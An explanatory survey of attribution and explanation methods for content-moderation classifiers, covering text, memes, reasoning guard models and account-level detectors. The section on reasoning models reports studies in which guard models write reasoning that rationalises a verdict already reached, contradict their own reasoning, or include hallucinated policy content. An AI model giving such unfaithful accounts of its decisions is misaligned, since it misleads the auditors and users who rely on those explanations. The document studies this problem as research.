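The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For the toy nudity classifier, whose plain gradient map was blank, integrated gradients would give each skin patch an attribution of 0.5.

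For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every embedding is all zeros. No real text has such embeddings, but they argue that the baseline works because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. They found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually bring the sum within 5% of its correct value, and they advise developers to check this each time. The method often needs far less computation than sampling Shapley values. When they tested it on a model that sorts questions by the type of answer needed, the highlights showed that the name "charles" made the model classify a question as needing a yes-or-no answer.

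On the two-word example, integrated gradients may or may not match the Shapley values. Let a and b run from 0 (the word has faded out completely) to 1 (the word is fully present), with a for "immigrants" and b for "vermin". One formula that fits all four scores is

0.1 + 0.1a + 0.2b + 0.5ab

and integrated gradients then gives 0.35 and 0.45. But the formula 0.1 + 0.1a + 0.2b + 0.5a²b fits the four scores just as well, and for that one the attributions are about 0.43 and 0.37. "Immigrants" is now the more important word, although the two classifiers give identical scores to every version of the post that anyone could type. The difference lies entirely in how they score half-faded words, which no user will ever post.

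Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example, the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole change in output to x₁, while Shapley values credit half to each variable. They admit that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

### Choices that change the highlight but not the model

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they want studies to report these along with the heat map. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement comes from settings that people rarely mention.

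A word's attribution depends on the baseline, which is the text put in its place for comparison. Suppose a classifier gives the post "Muslims run this shop" a score of 0.50. The score falls to 0.10 with a blank in place of "Muslims", and to 0.45 with "Christians". The attribution of "Muslims" is therefore 0.40 against the blank and only 0.05 against "Christians". The larger number measures the effect of naming a religious group at all, and the smaller one measures the difference between the two groups. An auditor who saw only one of these numbers could easily draw the wrong conclusion about bias.

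A word's attribution also depends on whether the software deletes the word or masks it with a neutral token. Deleting "never" from "I would never hurt women" turns a reassurance into a threat, so the score will probably rise sharply and "never" will get a large negative attribution. The classifier may score the masked sentence quite differently. LIME's default version masks words with an unknown-word token, while the German tutorial deletes them. Lopardo and colleagues show for a small model that a word's LIME attribution is close to zero whenever the classifier treats the word much like the unknown-word token, so the choice of that token can make a word look unimportant.

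Then there is the sign. Imagine a token whose embedding has only two numbers, (1, 2), and whose gradient is (3, −3). Researchers have several ways to reduce this gradient to a single attribution:

mean of the gradient: 0

sum of absolute values (the L1 norm): 6

square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm): about 4.2

gradient times input: 3 × 1 + (−3) × 2 = −3

For the same model, a token can appear irrelevant, very important, or evidence against a violation, depending on how its gradient is reduced to a single score. The L1 and L2 norms discard the sign, as plain gradient maps of images do, so a word like "condemn" that counts against a violation could look like evidence for one.

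Finally, the software has to combine the attributions of a word's pieces. If a misspelt slur is split into four pieces with an attribution of 0.1 each, the sum is 0.4 and the mean is 0.1. Compared with an ordinary one-token word with an attribution of 0.2, the slur looks twice as important by the sum and half as important by the mean. Summing seems the better default for signed attributions, because it keeps the total equal to the change in score. Averaging, which the German tutorial uses, understates the importance of the unusual spellings that people use to get past filters.

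### The dispute over attention weights

The attention weights of a text transformer look like a ready-made highlight. Each attention step computes a weighted sum:

output = Σ_t α_t v_t

The weight α_t belongs to token t, and v_t is a list of numbers computed from that token. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Reading them requires white-box access, but a single run of the model produces all of them, so obtaining them takes almost no extra computation.

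Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether these weights explain why a model made its prediction. They mainly used recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time, with an attention step added. Their data included film reviews, news and medical notes. They argued that if attention explained the predictions, words with high weights should also rank as important when measured by gradients and by word removal, and very different weights should lead to different predictions.

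The first expectation mostly failed. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on film reviews and around 0.1 on one set of newsgroup messages. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, both correlations were about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into each position before the attention step, so a weight shown on "waste" may reflect the words around it.

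For the second, they kept the rest of the trained model fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the prediction. They often found such weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the altered ones highlighted "was", yet the prediction was 0.01 with both. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed that prediction by a median of 0.006. Medical notes from patients with diabetes were an exception, apparently because a few words in them are near-certain evidence. A post with an unmistakable slur might behave the same way, though nobody in this exchange tested hate speech.

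Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so choosing arbitrary weights for each text separately gives the search too much freedom. They also argued that attention could be *an* explanation without being the only one.

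They first checked whether the models needed attention by forcing every word to have the same weight. On one set of news articles, the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. An attention highlight for such a model is close to meaningless, since the model does almost as well when all the weights are equal. They also retrained models from different random starting points and found that on some data the weights varied a good deal even when no one was trying to change them.

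Next, they trained complete models to copy the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. This was harder than altering the weights one text at a time, but it still worked. On film reviews, one such model had clearly different weights and an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original.

In their last test, they gave the weights to a simple model that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to make them differ from the originals. The original weights evidently picked out useful words. But a word can be useful for the task in general without being the reason for a particular prediction, so this result is weaker support for attention highlights than it first appears.

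The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the alternative attention weights they found should concern anyone who wants a single faithful account of a prediction. They defend attention mostly as a source of plausible explanations, and as a partial view of how the model works.

Later work has mostly favoured other methods. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites Serrano and Smith's finding that attention weights combined with their gradients rank words better than attention weights alone. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon. Lopardo and colleagues then showed mathematically, for a single-layer transformer, that gradients and LIME depend on the attention weights but also reflect what the model does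 with the information afterwards, which the weights alone leave out.

For example, suppose a post has two tokens with attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the final layer turns their values into 0 and 4. The raw score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. An attention highlight would colour the first token darkest, although it adds nothing to this sum. Deleting that token would give the second one a weight of 1 and raise the score to 4, so the first token's presence lowers the score.

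The proofs of Lopardo and colleagues cover only one-layer models, but there is little reason to expect attention to explain deeper models better, since they mix the tokens again at every layer. Some researchers still use attention as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does this for legal texts, then checks the result by removing the sentences with the highest weights and rerunning the model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) likewise uses attention visualisations to form hypotheses and interventions on the model to provide evidence. For a moderation classifier, an attention highlight is therefore a quick first guess. An auditor who can run the model to get the weights can also delete a few words and see how the score changes, and should always do so.

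### Software and a moderation dashboard

The SHAP library usually shows words that raise the score in red and words that lower it in blue. Another of its plots starts at the base value and adds the attributions one by one. For the two-word post, this plot would run from 0.10 to 0.45 and then to 0.90. Readers can easily mistake the 0.45 for the score of the post with only "immigrants" visible, which is 0.2.

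Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) built *ferret*, a Python library that runs gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP on the same text and scores the results for faithfulness and plausibility. It works directly with models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Attanasio and colleagues contrast it with the Learning Interpretability Tool, which also offers several explanation methods but runs mainly as a graphical interface in a web browser. *Ferret* is easier to build into an automated check, while the browser tool suits exploring a model by hand.

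The example in the ferret paper is a good reason to run more than one method. A sentiment classifier gave "Great movie for a great nap!" a 92% probability of being positive. SHAP gave each "great" an attribution of 0.35. LIME gave the same two words −0.07 and −0.24, and gave its largest positive attribution to "nap". One version of integrated gradients gave every token a negative attribution. By completeness, the model would have scored the baseline as even more positive than the sentence, unless tokens missing from the display made up the difference. Ferret's faithfulness scores favoured SHAP overall, but someone who had run only LIME would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

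In *Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media*, Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues use SHAP in a dashboard for moderators. The dashboard shows a post with a heat map over its words, a gauge of the model's confidence, a bar chart of the most influential words, and similar posts. Moderators accept or reject the label. If the post is hateful, they also choose a penalty and one of three levels of intensity, from intimidation to the promotion of violence.

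The bar chart explains only the model's decision about whether the post is hateful. A separate model predicts the level, and it was right only 38% of the time in English and 48% in German. In English, moderators tended to choose harsher penalties for higher levels, so the level prediction bears most directly on the penalty, but it is the less accurate of the two predictions and the chart doesn't explain it.

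Geleta and colleagues tested the dashboard with 40 volunteers, most of them students. Among those who judged German posts, the dashboard group agreed with the suggested labels most often, 76% of the time. Among those who judged English posts, agreement was highest with AI labels that a person had revised. The researchers take the German result as a sign of better decisions, but they measured agreement with the suggested labels. The German classifier was only 68% accurate on its test data, so some of the extra agreement may have been with its mistakes.

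## Explaining decisions on memes and decisions by language models

In the post "Those immigrants are vermin", two words raised the score more together than separately, and each highlighting method had to decide how to count their joint effect. In a hateful meme made from a harmless picture and a harmless caption, the joint effect can be nearly the whole score. Suppose a classifier gives one meme these scores:

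neither part visible: 0.05

only the picture visible: 0.1

only the caption visible: 0.1

both visible: 0.9

Whichever part comes first adds 0.05, and the other then adds 0.8. The Shapley value of each part is the average of the two, 0.425. The interaction term measures how much the parts add together beyond what they add separately:

f(both) − f(picture) − f(caption) + f(neither) = 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.75

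Now suppose a second classifier also scores the full meme 0.9 and the blank one 0.05, but gives 0.475 to either part alone. The Shapley values are again 0.425 each, so the highlights would look identical, but the interaction term is zero. This classifier responds to the picture and the caption separately, so it would give a raised score to any innocent meme that reused the picture. An auditor with only black-box access can get the four scores and use them to tell which kind of classifier a platform has, which isn't possible from the two separate highlights.

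A meme's caption is usually printed on the picture. If the classifier processes the whole image, an engineer who wants to blank out the caption has to paint over the lettering as well as empty the separate text input.

Some memes also depend on a fact that is in neither the image nor the text. *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes* (Hee, Chong and Lee, 2023) gives the example of a photo of Anne Frank's wax figure with a caption about an oven and a smell of gas. A highlight can mark the face and the word "gas", but it cannot show the connection to the Holocaust. For the study, annotators wrote 3,304 short reasons for 3,228 hateful memes, and the researchers trained models to generate such reasons. People rated the output of one of the weaker models 4.67 out of 5 for fluency but only 2.68 for relevance. Even a perfect reason would explain why the meme is hateful, not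 why a particular classifier flagged it, because the generator never receives the classifier's score.

### What attribution found in meme classifiers

Models that combine picture and text beat models that use only one of them. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) cites this result from the Hateful Memes Challenge, a competition for which Facebook released about 10,000 labelled memes. Better accuracy doesn't prove that a model has learned how picture and text interact, because it could be adding up separate clues from each.

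Hee, Lee and Chong (2022), in *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, examined four hateful meme classifiers, all versions of VilBERT or VisualBERT. Each receives the words of the caption and 100 regions of the picture selected by an object detector. The researchers computed normalised gradients for all these inputs and summed them separately for text and picture. Over 500 test memes, the text totals averaged 3.0 to 3.2 and the picture totals 4.1 to 7.7, so they concluded that the picture contributes more.

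That conclusion is shaky. As the researchers acknowledge, the captions averaged only 14 words, so the image total covered about seven times as many inputs as the text total. For VisualBERT, the totals average roughly 0.08 per image region and 0.21 per word, which ranks text above image. Separate totals also leave out the interaction between image and text, which makes memes difficult to classify. Blanking out each part and scoring the meme again would have been a more direct test.

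They used attention weights to look for links between the parts. In a meme that calls a woman a "dishwasher", some of VisualBERT's attention heads (separate sets of attention weights within a layer) connected part of that word to the image regions that showed her. They displayed only the four heads that showed such links best and the nine top-ranked regions. Like other attention highlights, these images don't show that the links affected the score.

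The mistakes they examined are more informative. VisualBERT flagged a meme with the harmless sentence "goat meat is very popular in Islamic countries". The word "Islamic" had little connection to any part of the picture, so the researchers suspect a bias in how the model handles text alone. The model also flagged a joke about ordering a dishwasher and getting a sandwich maker, printed on a picture of a woman. The dataset labels this meme non-hateful, but the model may have been right.

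### Showing similar memes instead

Another approach leaves the meme whole and shows the moderator training examples that the model represents in a similar way. Thakur, Ilievski and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal and Explainable Internet Meme Classification*, pass each meme through CLIP and a language model trained on tweets, then through a small trained network. The network's last hidden layer turns the meme into a vector of 128 numbers. The software compares this vector with the stored vector for every training meme, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. It then displays the closest matches with their labels.

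For a meme about women and kitchens, the combined model retrieved three misogynous memes, two of them on the same subject. The text-only version was also confident and correct, so a moderator who saw only its verdict would have had no reason to doubt it, but none of the memes it retrieved was about women and kitchens.

A moderator shown similar memes still has to guess what they have in common, which could be the joke, the typeface or the presence of a woman. The retrieved memes also don't determine the verdict, which the network's final layer produces using its learned weights. Thakur and colleagues also tried a method in which the verdict does depend on the closest stored example. Its F1 score for misogyny was 0.648, against 0.701 for the network, and the method ended up storing every training meme as an example. On Facebook's hateful memes, the better of the two methods scored only 0.583,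 so its examples would often have accompanied a wrong verdict.

### Token attribution when the model reasons first

If a classifier built on a language model answers immediately, token attribution works much as it does for other text classifiers. The score is the probability of a verdict such as "violates", and attribution may highlight words in the policy as well as in the post.

This becomes much harder to interpret when the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, describes the process with a formula that amounts to

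P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

where x is the input, r is the reasoning and y is the verdict. The verdict depends on the post and also on text that the model has just written about the post.

In a hypothetical case, a model writes that a post "compares immigrants to vermin, which the policy forbids", and then gives "violates" a probability of 0.99. An engineer deletes "vermin" from the post but keeps the model's original reasoning. The probability falls only to 0.97, because the reasoning still contains the word. When she has the model reason afresh from the edited post, the probability falls to 0.10. The attribution of "vermin", measured as the drop in probability, is 0.02 with the original reasoning and 0.89 with the new reasoning.

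When a language model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, there are two correct ways to measure a word's effect on that verdict. The direct effect is the word's effect on the final step, and the total effect also includes its effect through the reasoning. A gradient taken at the verdict normally measures only the direct effect, so the most strongly highlighted words may come from the model's reasoning rather than the post. Users and auditors usually want to know the total effect, but measuring it takes many runs. The reasoning can vary from run to run, so each version of the post needs several samples. With 20 samples per version, deleting the words of a 30-word post one at a time takes 620 runs, including those for the original post.

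*Demystifying Hateful Content* (Hee and Lee, 2025) presents IntMeme, a meme classifier in which a multimodal model first writes a three-sentence interpretation of the meme. One network then processes the interpretation, another processes the meme, and a final layer combines the two. When the researchers ran LIME on the interpretation of one meme, it highlighted words such as "dangerous" and "violence". Many of the highlighted words did not appear in the memes' own text. The researchers think the highlights help people understand the decision, which is fair, but the person who posted the meme would see an explanation that includes many words she didn't write.

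The interpretations improved accuracy. Hee and Lee measured it by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random hateful meme above a random harmless one. On Facebook's memes, the better version of IntMeme reached 81.5%, compared with 78.5% using the meme alone and 77.3% using the interpretation alone. On two other datasets, of misogynous memes and memes about COVID-19, it scored about one point higher than the meme alone. The classifier evidently performs quite well without the interpretation, so a correct verdict doesn't mean the interpretation was right.

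In one case, a meme showed a crowd with rainbow flags, and its caption called the people in the street mentally ill. The interpretation described the meme as being about mental illness in the community and did not identify the attack on LGBT people. IntMeme still correctly classified the meme as hateful, and LIME highlighted "mentally", "mental" and "ill". Three students rated the interpretations of 150 hateful memes. Accuracy averaged 3.21 out of 5, and 66 of the 150 scored 3 or less.

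### Removing the quoted words

Written reasons often quote the post, which gives an engineer something to test. If the model flagged the post because of the quoted words, then removing them should change the verdict, or at least lower the score. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, make this test one of four parts of a score for written reasons about hate speech:

- Conclusion: 1 if the reason states whether the text is hateful, otherwise 0.
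- Quotation faithfulness: how far the probability of "hateful" moves when the software masks the quoted words. For a non-hateful verdict, it is 1 minus that change. A reason that quotes nothing, or quotes the entire post, gets 0.
- Target group: 1 if the reason names a protected group from a chosen list, such as the United Nations' or a platform's own.
- Consistency: for a hateful verdict, 1 if quotation faithfulness is at least 0.3 and the reason names a group.

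HateXScore is the unweighted average of the four scores. Suppose a model gives the vermin post a probability of 0.9 of being hateful, and its explanation quotes "vermin", names immigrants and concludes that the post is hateful. If masking "vermin" lowers the probability to 0.2, quotation faithfulness is 0.7 and HateXScore is (1 + 0.7 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.925. If masking it lowers the probability only to 0.85, quotation faithfulness is 0.05, consistency is 0, and HateXScore is about 0.51.

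Hu and Lee tested seven language models on six datasets. The table shows GPT-4o, which had the highest total, and the much smaller Mistral-7B. GPT-4o was released in 2024 and has since been superseded.

| Dataset | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: quotation | GPT-4o: total | Mistral-7B: accuracy | Mistral-7B: quotation | Mistral-7B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.766 | 0.677 | 0.881 | 0.670 | 0.195 | 0.583 |
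| Latent Hatred | 0.723 | 0.677 | 0.829 | 0.403 | 0.216 | 0.565 |
| HASOC | 0.562 | 0.850 | 0.832 | 0.572 | 0.385 | 0.530 |
| HateCheck | 0.922 | 0.813 | 0.901 | 0.853 | 0.156 | 0.551 |
| ToxiCN (Chinese) | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.906 | 0.653 | 0.298 | 0.548 |
| KOLD (Korean) | 0.741 | 0.792 | 0.942 | 0.552 | 0.217 | 0.411 |

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it quotes the words that affected its verdicts. On HateCheck, Mistral-7B was right 85% of the time, but the words it quoted mostly had little effect on its verdicts. On HASOC, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o were about equally accurate, yet GPT-4o's quotation score was more than twice as high. Larger models did not always have higher quotation scores either. On HASOC, the score fell from 0.383 for the smallest Gemma model to 0.295 for the largest.

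The quotation score is the most useful number here, but the total tends to hide it. Mistral-7B's total of 0.551 on HateCheck looks mediocre rather than alarming because a reason gets half the marks just for stating a conclusion and naming a group. The quotation score also ignores the direction of the effect, so it counts quoted words as faithful even if masking them makes the post look *more* hateful. Under the published formulas, no reason for a non-hateful verdict can score above 0.75, however good it is.

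Hu and Lee also had three annotators judge 600 of GPT-4o's reasons, and the annotators' judgments agreed well with the automatic quotation scores. But the annotators could judge only whether the quoted words seemed to have influenced the verdict, so their judgments measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

A high total did help find doubtful labels. When a model's decision conflicted with the dataset's label, annotators agreed with the model 74.8% of the time if its reason scored above 0.5, and 22.7% of the time otherwise. In one case, the text "hate white people" was labelled non-hateful in the Latent Hatred dataset.

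### Whether the reasoning led to the verdict

Masking a quotation shows whether words in the post affected the verdict, but not whether the written reasoning did. A model could reach a verdict because of the word "vermin" and then write reasoning to fit it. Na looked for this in GuardReasoner, an open model that reasons before deciding whether a chatbot's prompts and replies are harmful. Regenerating the reasoning several times changed the majority verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to recognise a harmful verdict from the model's internal state. The probe's confidence was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the end.

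Na concludes that the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached. The repeated runs are weak evidence for this, since a model that reasoned well would also reach the same answer each time. The probe is better evidence, and so is a comparison in which Na trained the same small model with and without reasoning. Its average F1 score was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without.

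All this concerns fairly simple judgments about chatbot conversations. Na expects reasoning to matter more when a policy has several steps or conditions, as many platform policies do. *AdaGuard* (2026), which includes tests on policies not used in training, found that reasoning improved verdicts on net. A more direct test would be to edit the reasoning, for instance by changing "the post attacks immigrants" to "the post quotes an attack on immigrants", and check whether the verdict changes too.

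A model's verdict sometimes openly contradicts its reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found models that identified a harm in their reasoning and then answered "safe", as well as models that described harmless content and answered "unsafe". The paper assesses separately whether each reason applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from it. Training on examples that met both standards, along with an adjustment to the model's internal representations, reduced both kinds of mismatch.

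However, a reason can pass both tests without having caused the verdict. In ConsisGuard's training data, a larger model wrote the reasons after receiving the correct answers, and GuardReasoner's training examples also contain reasoning written to support a known verdict. This training teaches models what a good justification looks like, which is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that they base their verdicts on one. *RealGuard* (2026) has a second model predict the label mainly from the written reason. This checks whether the reason supports the label, but the label can still be wrong, as in one of RealGuard's published failures.

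*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested language models that grade summaries. It altered the labels attached to the material and found that the models' explanations for their grades were frequently rationalisations. The study covered no moderation task and gave no confidence intervals, so it mainly shows that the problem isn't limited to safety models.

### Rules, exceptions and the open safety models

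Unlike a highlight, a written reason can name the rule, describe how the picture and caption work together, supply the missing history, or explain why an exception doesn't apply. In the Bluesky study, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, researchers asked models for short justifications with excerpts from the policy. When two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited exceptions. Highlights from both models might mark the same insult without showing that the dispute was about an exception.

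Gemma never cited 50.3% of the policy's 177 rules, and Qwen never cited 47.5%. Many rules may simply have been irrelevant to these posts. An auditor can test a cited rule like a quoted word, by deleting it and running the model again. The researchers ran a similar test on a larger scale by varying how much of the policy the models received. Between 95% and 96% of verdicts stayed the same, although adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of random posts that models flagged. Most verdicts evidently don't depend on the detailed rules, even if the model cites them in its reasons.

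Tests of open safety models have mostly measured the accuracy of their verdicts. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for gpt-oss-safeguard on a test that supplied several policies at once and counted an input as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger version was right on 46.3% of inputs and the smaller on 43.6%. These figures understate accuracy on individual policies. A model that was 86% accurate on each of five policies would score about 47% if its errors were independent. On an older moderation dataset, both versions had an F1 score of 82.9%.

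Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, had an F1 score of 0.14 on random Bluesky posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. Giving it the full policy did not close the gap. A platform that wants reasons based on its own rules can't assume that a specialised safety model will follow those rules.

OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it is supposed to apply. The company chose not to put direct training pressure on the reasoning because it wants developers to see how the model reaches its decisions. That probably makes the reasoning more informative for engineers, but it also makes it risky to send straight to users.

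Asking a language model for a list of the offending words instead of a full explanation doesn't avoid these problems. In an example from *X-MuTeST* (2026), language models picked out the explicit insult "dog" but missed two other terms that human annotators had marked. The paper attributes this to poor coverage of cultural context in languages with few training resources. Such a list looks like a highlight, but it is another written answer, and *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found computed attributions more reliable for detecting bias.

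## From flagged posts to a flagged account

A platform can flag an account by counting the posts that broke its rules, by pooling the scores of many posts into one number, or by running an account-level model, which scores the whole account from its behaviour and connections. Highlights on single posts help a lot in explaining a count, less in explaining a pooled score, and perhaps not at all in explaining an account-level model.

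### Counting violations

*Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes YouTube's strike system, which removes a channel after three strikes in 90 days. Someone who asks why she lost her channel can get a short and fairly complete answer that lists the three posts, their dates and the rules they broke. A highlight on each post could also show what the classifier reacted to.

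Even so, there is more than one correct way to divide the responsibility. Removing any one of the three strikes would have saved the channel, so occlusion gives each strike the whole responsibility, while Shapley values give each a third. The opposite happens when an account is past the limit. *Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion* (2023) puts users with five or more hateful posts in its most hateful group. If a user has six, removing one still leaves five, so occlusion gives each post an attribution of zero, as it did with the toy nudity classifier's two skin patches.

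Counting flagged posts also puts people who post a lot at a disadvantage. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts will flag about five in every 500. If its errors are independent, someone who writes 500 harmless posts has a better than even chance of being placed in the most hateful group.

Measuring the share of abusive posts avoids this problem. In *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection*, Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2021) describe a system for Greek news comments that labels users by this share. Users are red if they have more than ten comments and at least 66% are abusive, and green if fewer than 33% are. A user with six hateful comments out of 600 would be in the worst group by count but the best by share.

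### Pooling the scores of posts

In an illustrative example, a platform flags an account when its three highest post scores average above 0.7. One account has four posts, with scores of 0.95, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. An engineer removes each post in turn and recalculates the average:

| Post removed | Three highest scores left | Average | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.75 | Yes |
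| 0.95 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.57 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.95, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.62 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.95, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.72 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.95, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.75 | Yes |

This is occlusion with whole posts instead of words. The post that scored 0.95 has the largest effect and is decisive, since the account would not be flagged without it. The post that scored 0.8 is also decisive, which an engineer who stopped after the first test would have missed.

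Suppose she runs a perfectly faithful word highlight on the 0.95 post. Deleting one word lowers that post's score to 0.83, but the account's average falls only to 0.71, so the flag stays. Deleting a stronger word lowers the post's score to 0.35. The 0.4 post then replaces it in the top three, and the average falls to 0.57. No highlight within the 0.95 post could show that the 0.4 post affected this average.

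The same post could appear on an account whose next highest scores are 0.3 and 0.2. The average would then be 0.48, so the platform would do nothing, although the highlight would be identical. To explain the flag, the platform would also have to give the scores of the other posts, the threshold and the pooling rule.

The pooling rule can affect the result as much as any post. A plain average of all four scores is 0.66, below the threshold, while a rule that used only the highest score would flag the account at 0.95. Plain averages also let people offset a bad post by adding harmless ones. If someone posts the same abuse four times, removing one copy leaves the top-three average unchanged, so an engineer should remove similar posts as a group.

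### Facebook's Deep Entity Classification

Deep Entity Classification (DEC) is an unusually well documented account-level model. Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep Entity Classification* that Facebook had run DEC for more than two years and used it to deactivate hundreds of millions of accounts. They trained it to detect fake accounts, compromised accounts, spam and scams. It is not meant for genuine users who break the rules.

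DEC uses more than 20,000 features, and none of them describes the account directly. The software follows the account's links to friends, groups, posts, photos, devices and IP addresses, and usually goes one step further, for example to friends of friends. It then summarises the results as numbers, such as the average age of the account's friends or the number of accounts that have logged in from the same device.

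Xu and colleagues had a good reason to leave out the account's own features. In an experimental spam model, whether a user had posted a link became the dominant feature, and the model flagged almost everyone who posted links. A spammer could also evade the model by putting the link inside a picture, but he has much less control over how his friends behave.

A neural network compresses the features into 32 numbers, and a small set of decision trees turns those into the final score. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the model "lacks interpretability" and is hard to debug. The 32 numbers have no names, so a person could not interpret an attribution for one of them. An engineer would have to trace it back through the network to thousands of overlapping features. If she traced it to "friend requests sent by friends of friends", she would have a statistic about perhaps hundreds of people rather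 than a post to examine.

The attributions might not be stable either. To save computation, DEC uses at most 50 neighbours for each feature and draws a new random sample each time it scores the account. The score and its explanation could therefore change even if the account stays the same.

Xu and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this design. An attacker creates a cluster of abusive accounts and persuades a victim to accept their friend requests, until DEC mistakes her account for one of them. They think this would be difficult, because unanswered requests don't count and one abusive friend is not enough. But if it worked, highlights on her posts would be useless, since the evidence against her would come from other people's behaviour.

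Human reviewers agreed with at least 97% of the model's flags throughout a month of monitoring, and Xu and colleagues estimate that it cut the share of abusive accounts from 5.2% to 3.8%. At this scale, though, even 98% precision means two million mistakes in every 100 million flags. DEC gives flagged users a chance to pass a challenge or ask for human review.

Facebook has also built TIES, a model that learns from sequences of interactions between accounts, posts, pages and groups (Facebook, 2020). Fake accounts, for instance, attract different reactions than normal accounts do. An explanation of a TIES score might need to highlight a stretch of time instead of a word or a friend.

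### From an account's score to a penalty

As with a single post, explaining the score may not explain the penalty. Wilson and colleagues built a system for Instagram and Facebook that predicts what would happen after each possible action, such as showing a CAPTCHA (a test meant to stop bots) or disabling the account. It then chooses actions for all accounts together:

minimise total predicted abuse, subject to total predicted cost ≤ B

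Cost includes harm to innocent users, and B is the budget. The system reduced abuse from scraping, the automated copying of users' data, by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook compared with hand-written rules.

Because all accounts share the budget, the action taken against one account can depend on how many others look suspicious. When the engineers added a new cost measure, spending on text-message checks fell by 80% with no increase in abuse. Some users must have received a different action than they would have before, even if their behaviour was the same.

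### Explaining a bot detector with 20 features

A smaller model is much easier to explain. In *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) built a detector for Twitter bots, which are accounts run at least partly by software. It uses only 20 features from the user's profile. Eight come directly from Twitter, including the numbers of tweets, followers and likes and whether the account is verified. The other 12 are calculated and include tweets per hour since the account's creation, the ratio of followers to accounts followed, and the number of digits in the username. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, turns these features into a score from 0 (human) to 1 (bot).

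Yang and colleagues used SHAP to find out how each feature affected the score:

- Long usernames raised it, as did following many accounts or quickly following more.
- Verification lowered it.
- Many followers, many likes, a fast-growing number of likes and a high ratio of followers to accounts followed also lowered it.

This fits the idea that bots follow many accounts but attract few followers. However, Yang and colleagues warn that the picture is over-simplified because the features interact. Few likes usually make an account look more like a bot, but less so if the account is also gaining followers quickly. Reading "few likes" as a fixed penalty would therefore sometimes be badly wrong.

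The features also overlap, so a user can't change one without changing others. If she gains 1,000 followers, her follower count, follower growth rate and follower ratio all change, so the attribution of any one of them doesn't predict what would happen to her score.

Yang and colleagues add that the interpretation depends on the training data. By their published counts, celebrities made up 56% of the human accounts used to train the chosen model, so verification and large followings may have counted as signs of a human account partly because so many of the humans were famous. Some models did worse than chance when trained on one dataset and tested on another, so the same feature could plausibly suggest a human in one detector and a bot in another.

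### Attribution over a social graph

A social graph represents accounts as points and their relationships as links. *Hate begets Hate* (2019) uses one to find hateful users who avoid known slurs or share their hate through images. Users who have posted words from a hate lexicon at least twice start as hateful, and everyone else starts as non-hateful. The software then spreads these starting values along the links for five rounds.

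In a simplified, made-up network, Ana's new score is the average of Ben's and Cal's. Ben has used listed words in two posts, which is just enough to start him at 1, while Cal starts at 0. After one round Ana's score is 0.5, though she has never written a listed word. If Ben had left the listed words out of either post, he would have started at 0 and Ana's score would have been 0 too. The most informative word highlight for Ana's score is therefore in one of Ben's posts.

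Graph neural networks also pass information along links, but they learn from labelled examples how to combine it. *GNNExplainer* (2019) introduced an attribution method for these networks, which searches for a small set of links and features sufficient to preserve the model's prediction. For Ana, it might return the link to Ben and his use of listed words. The method needs white-box access, and a platform could hardly show Ana this result without exposing Ben.

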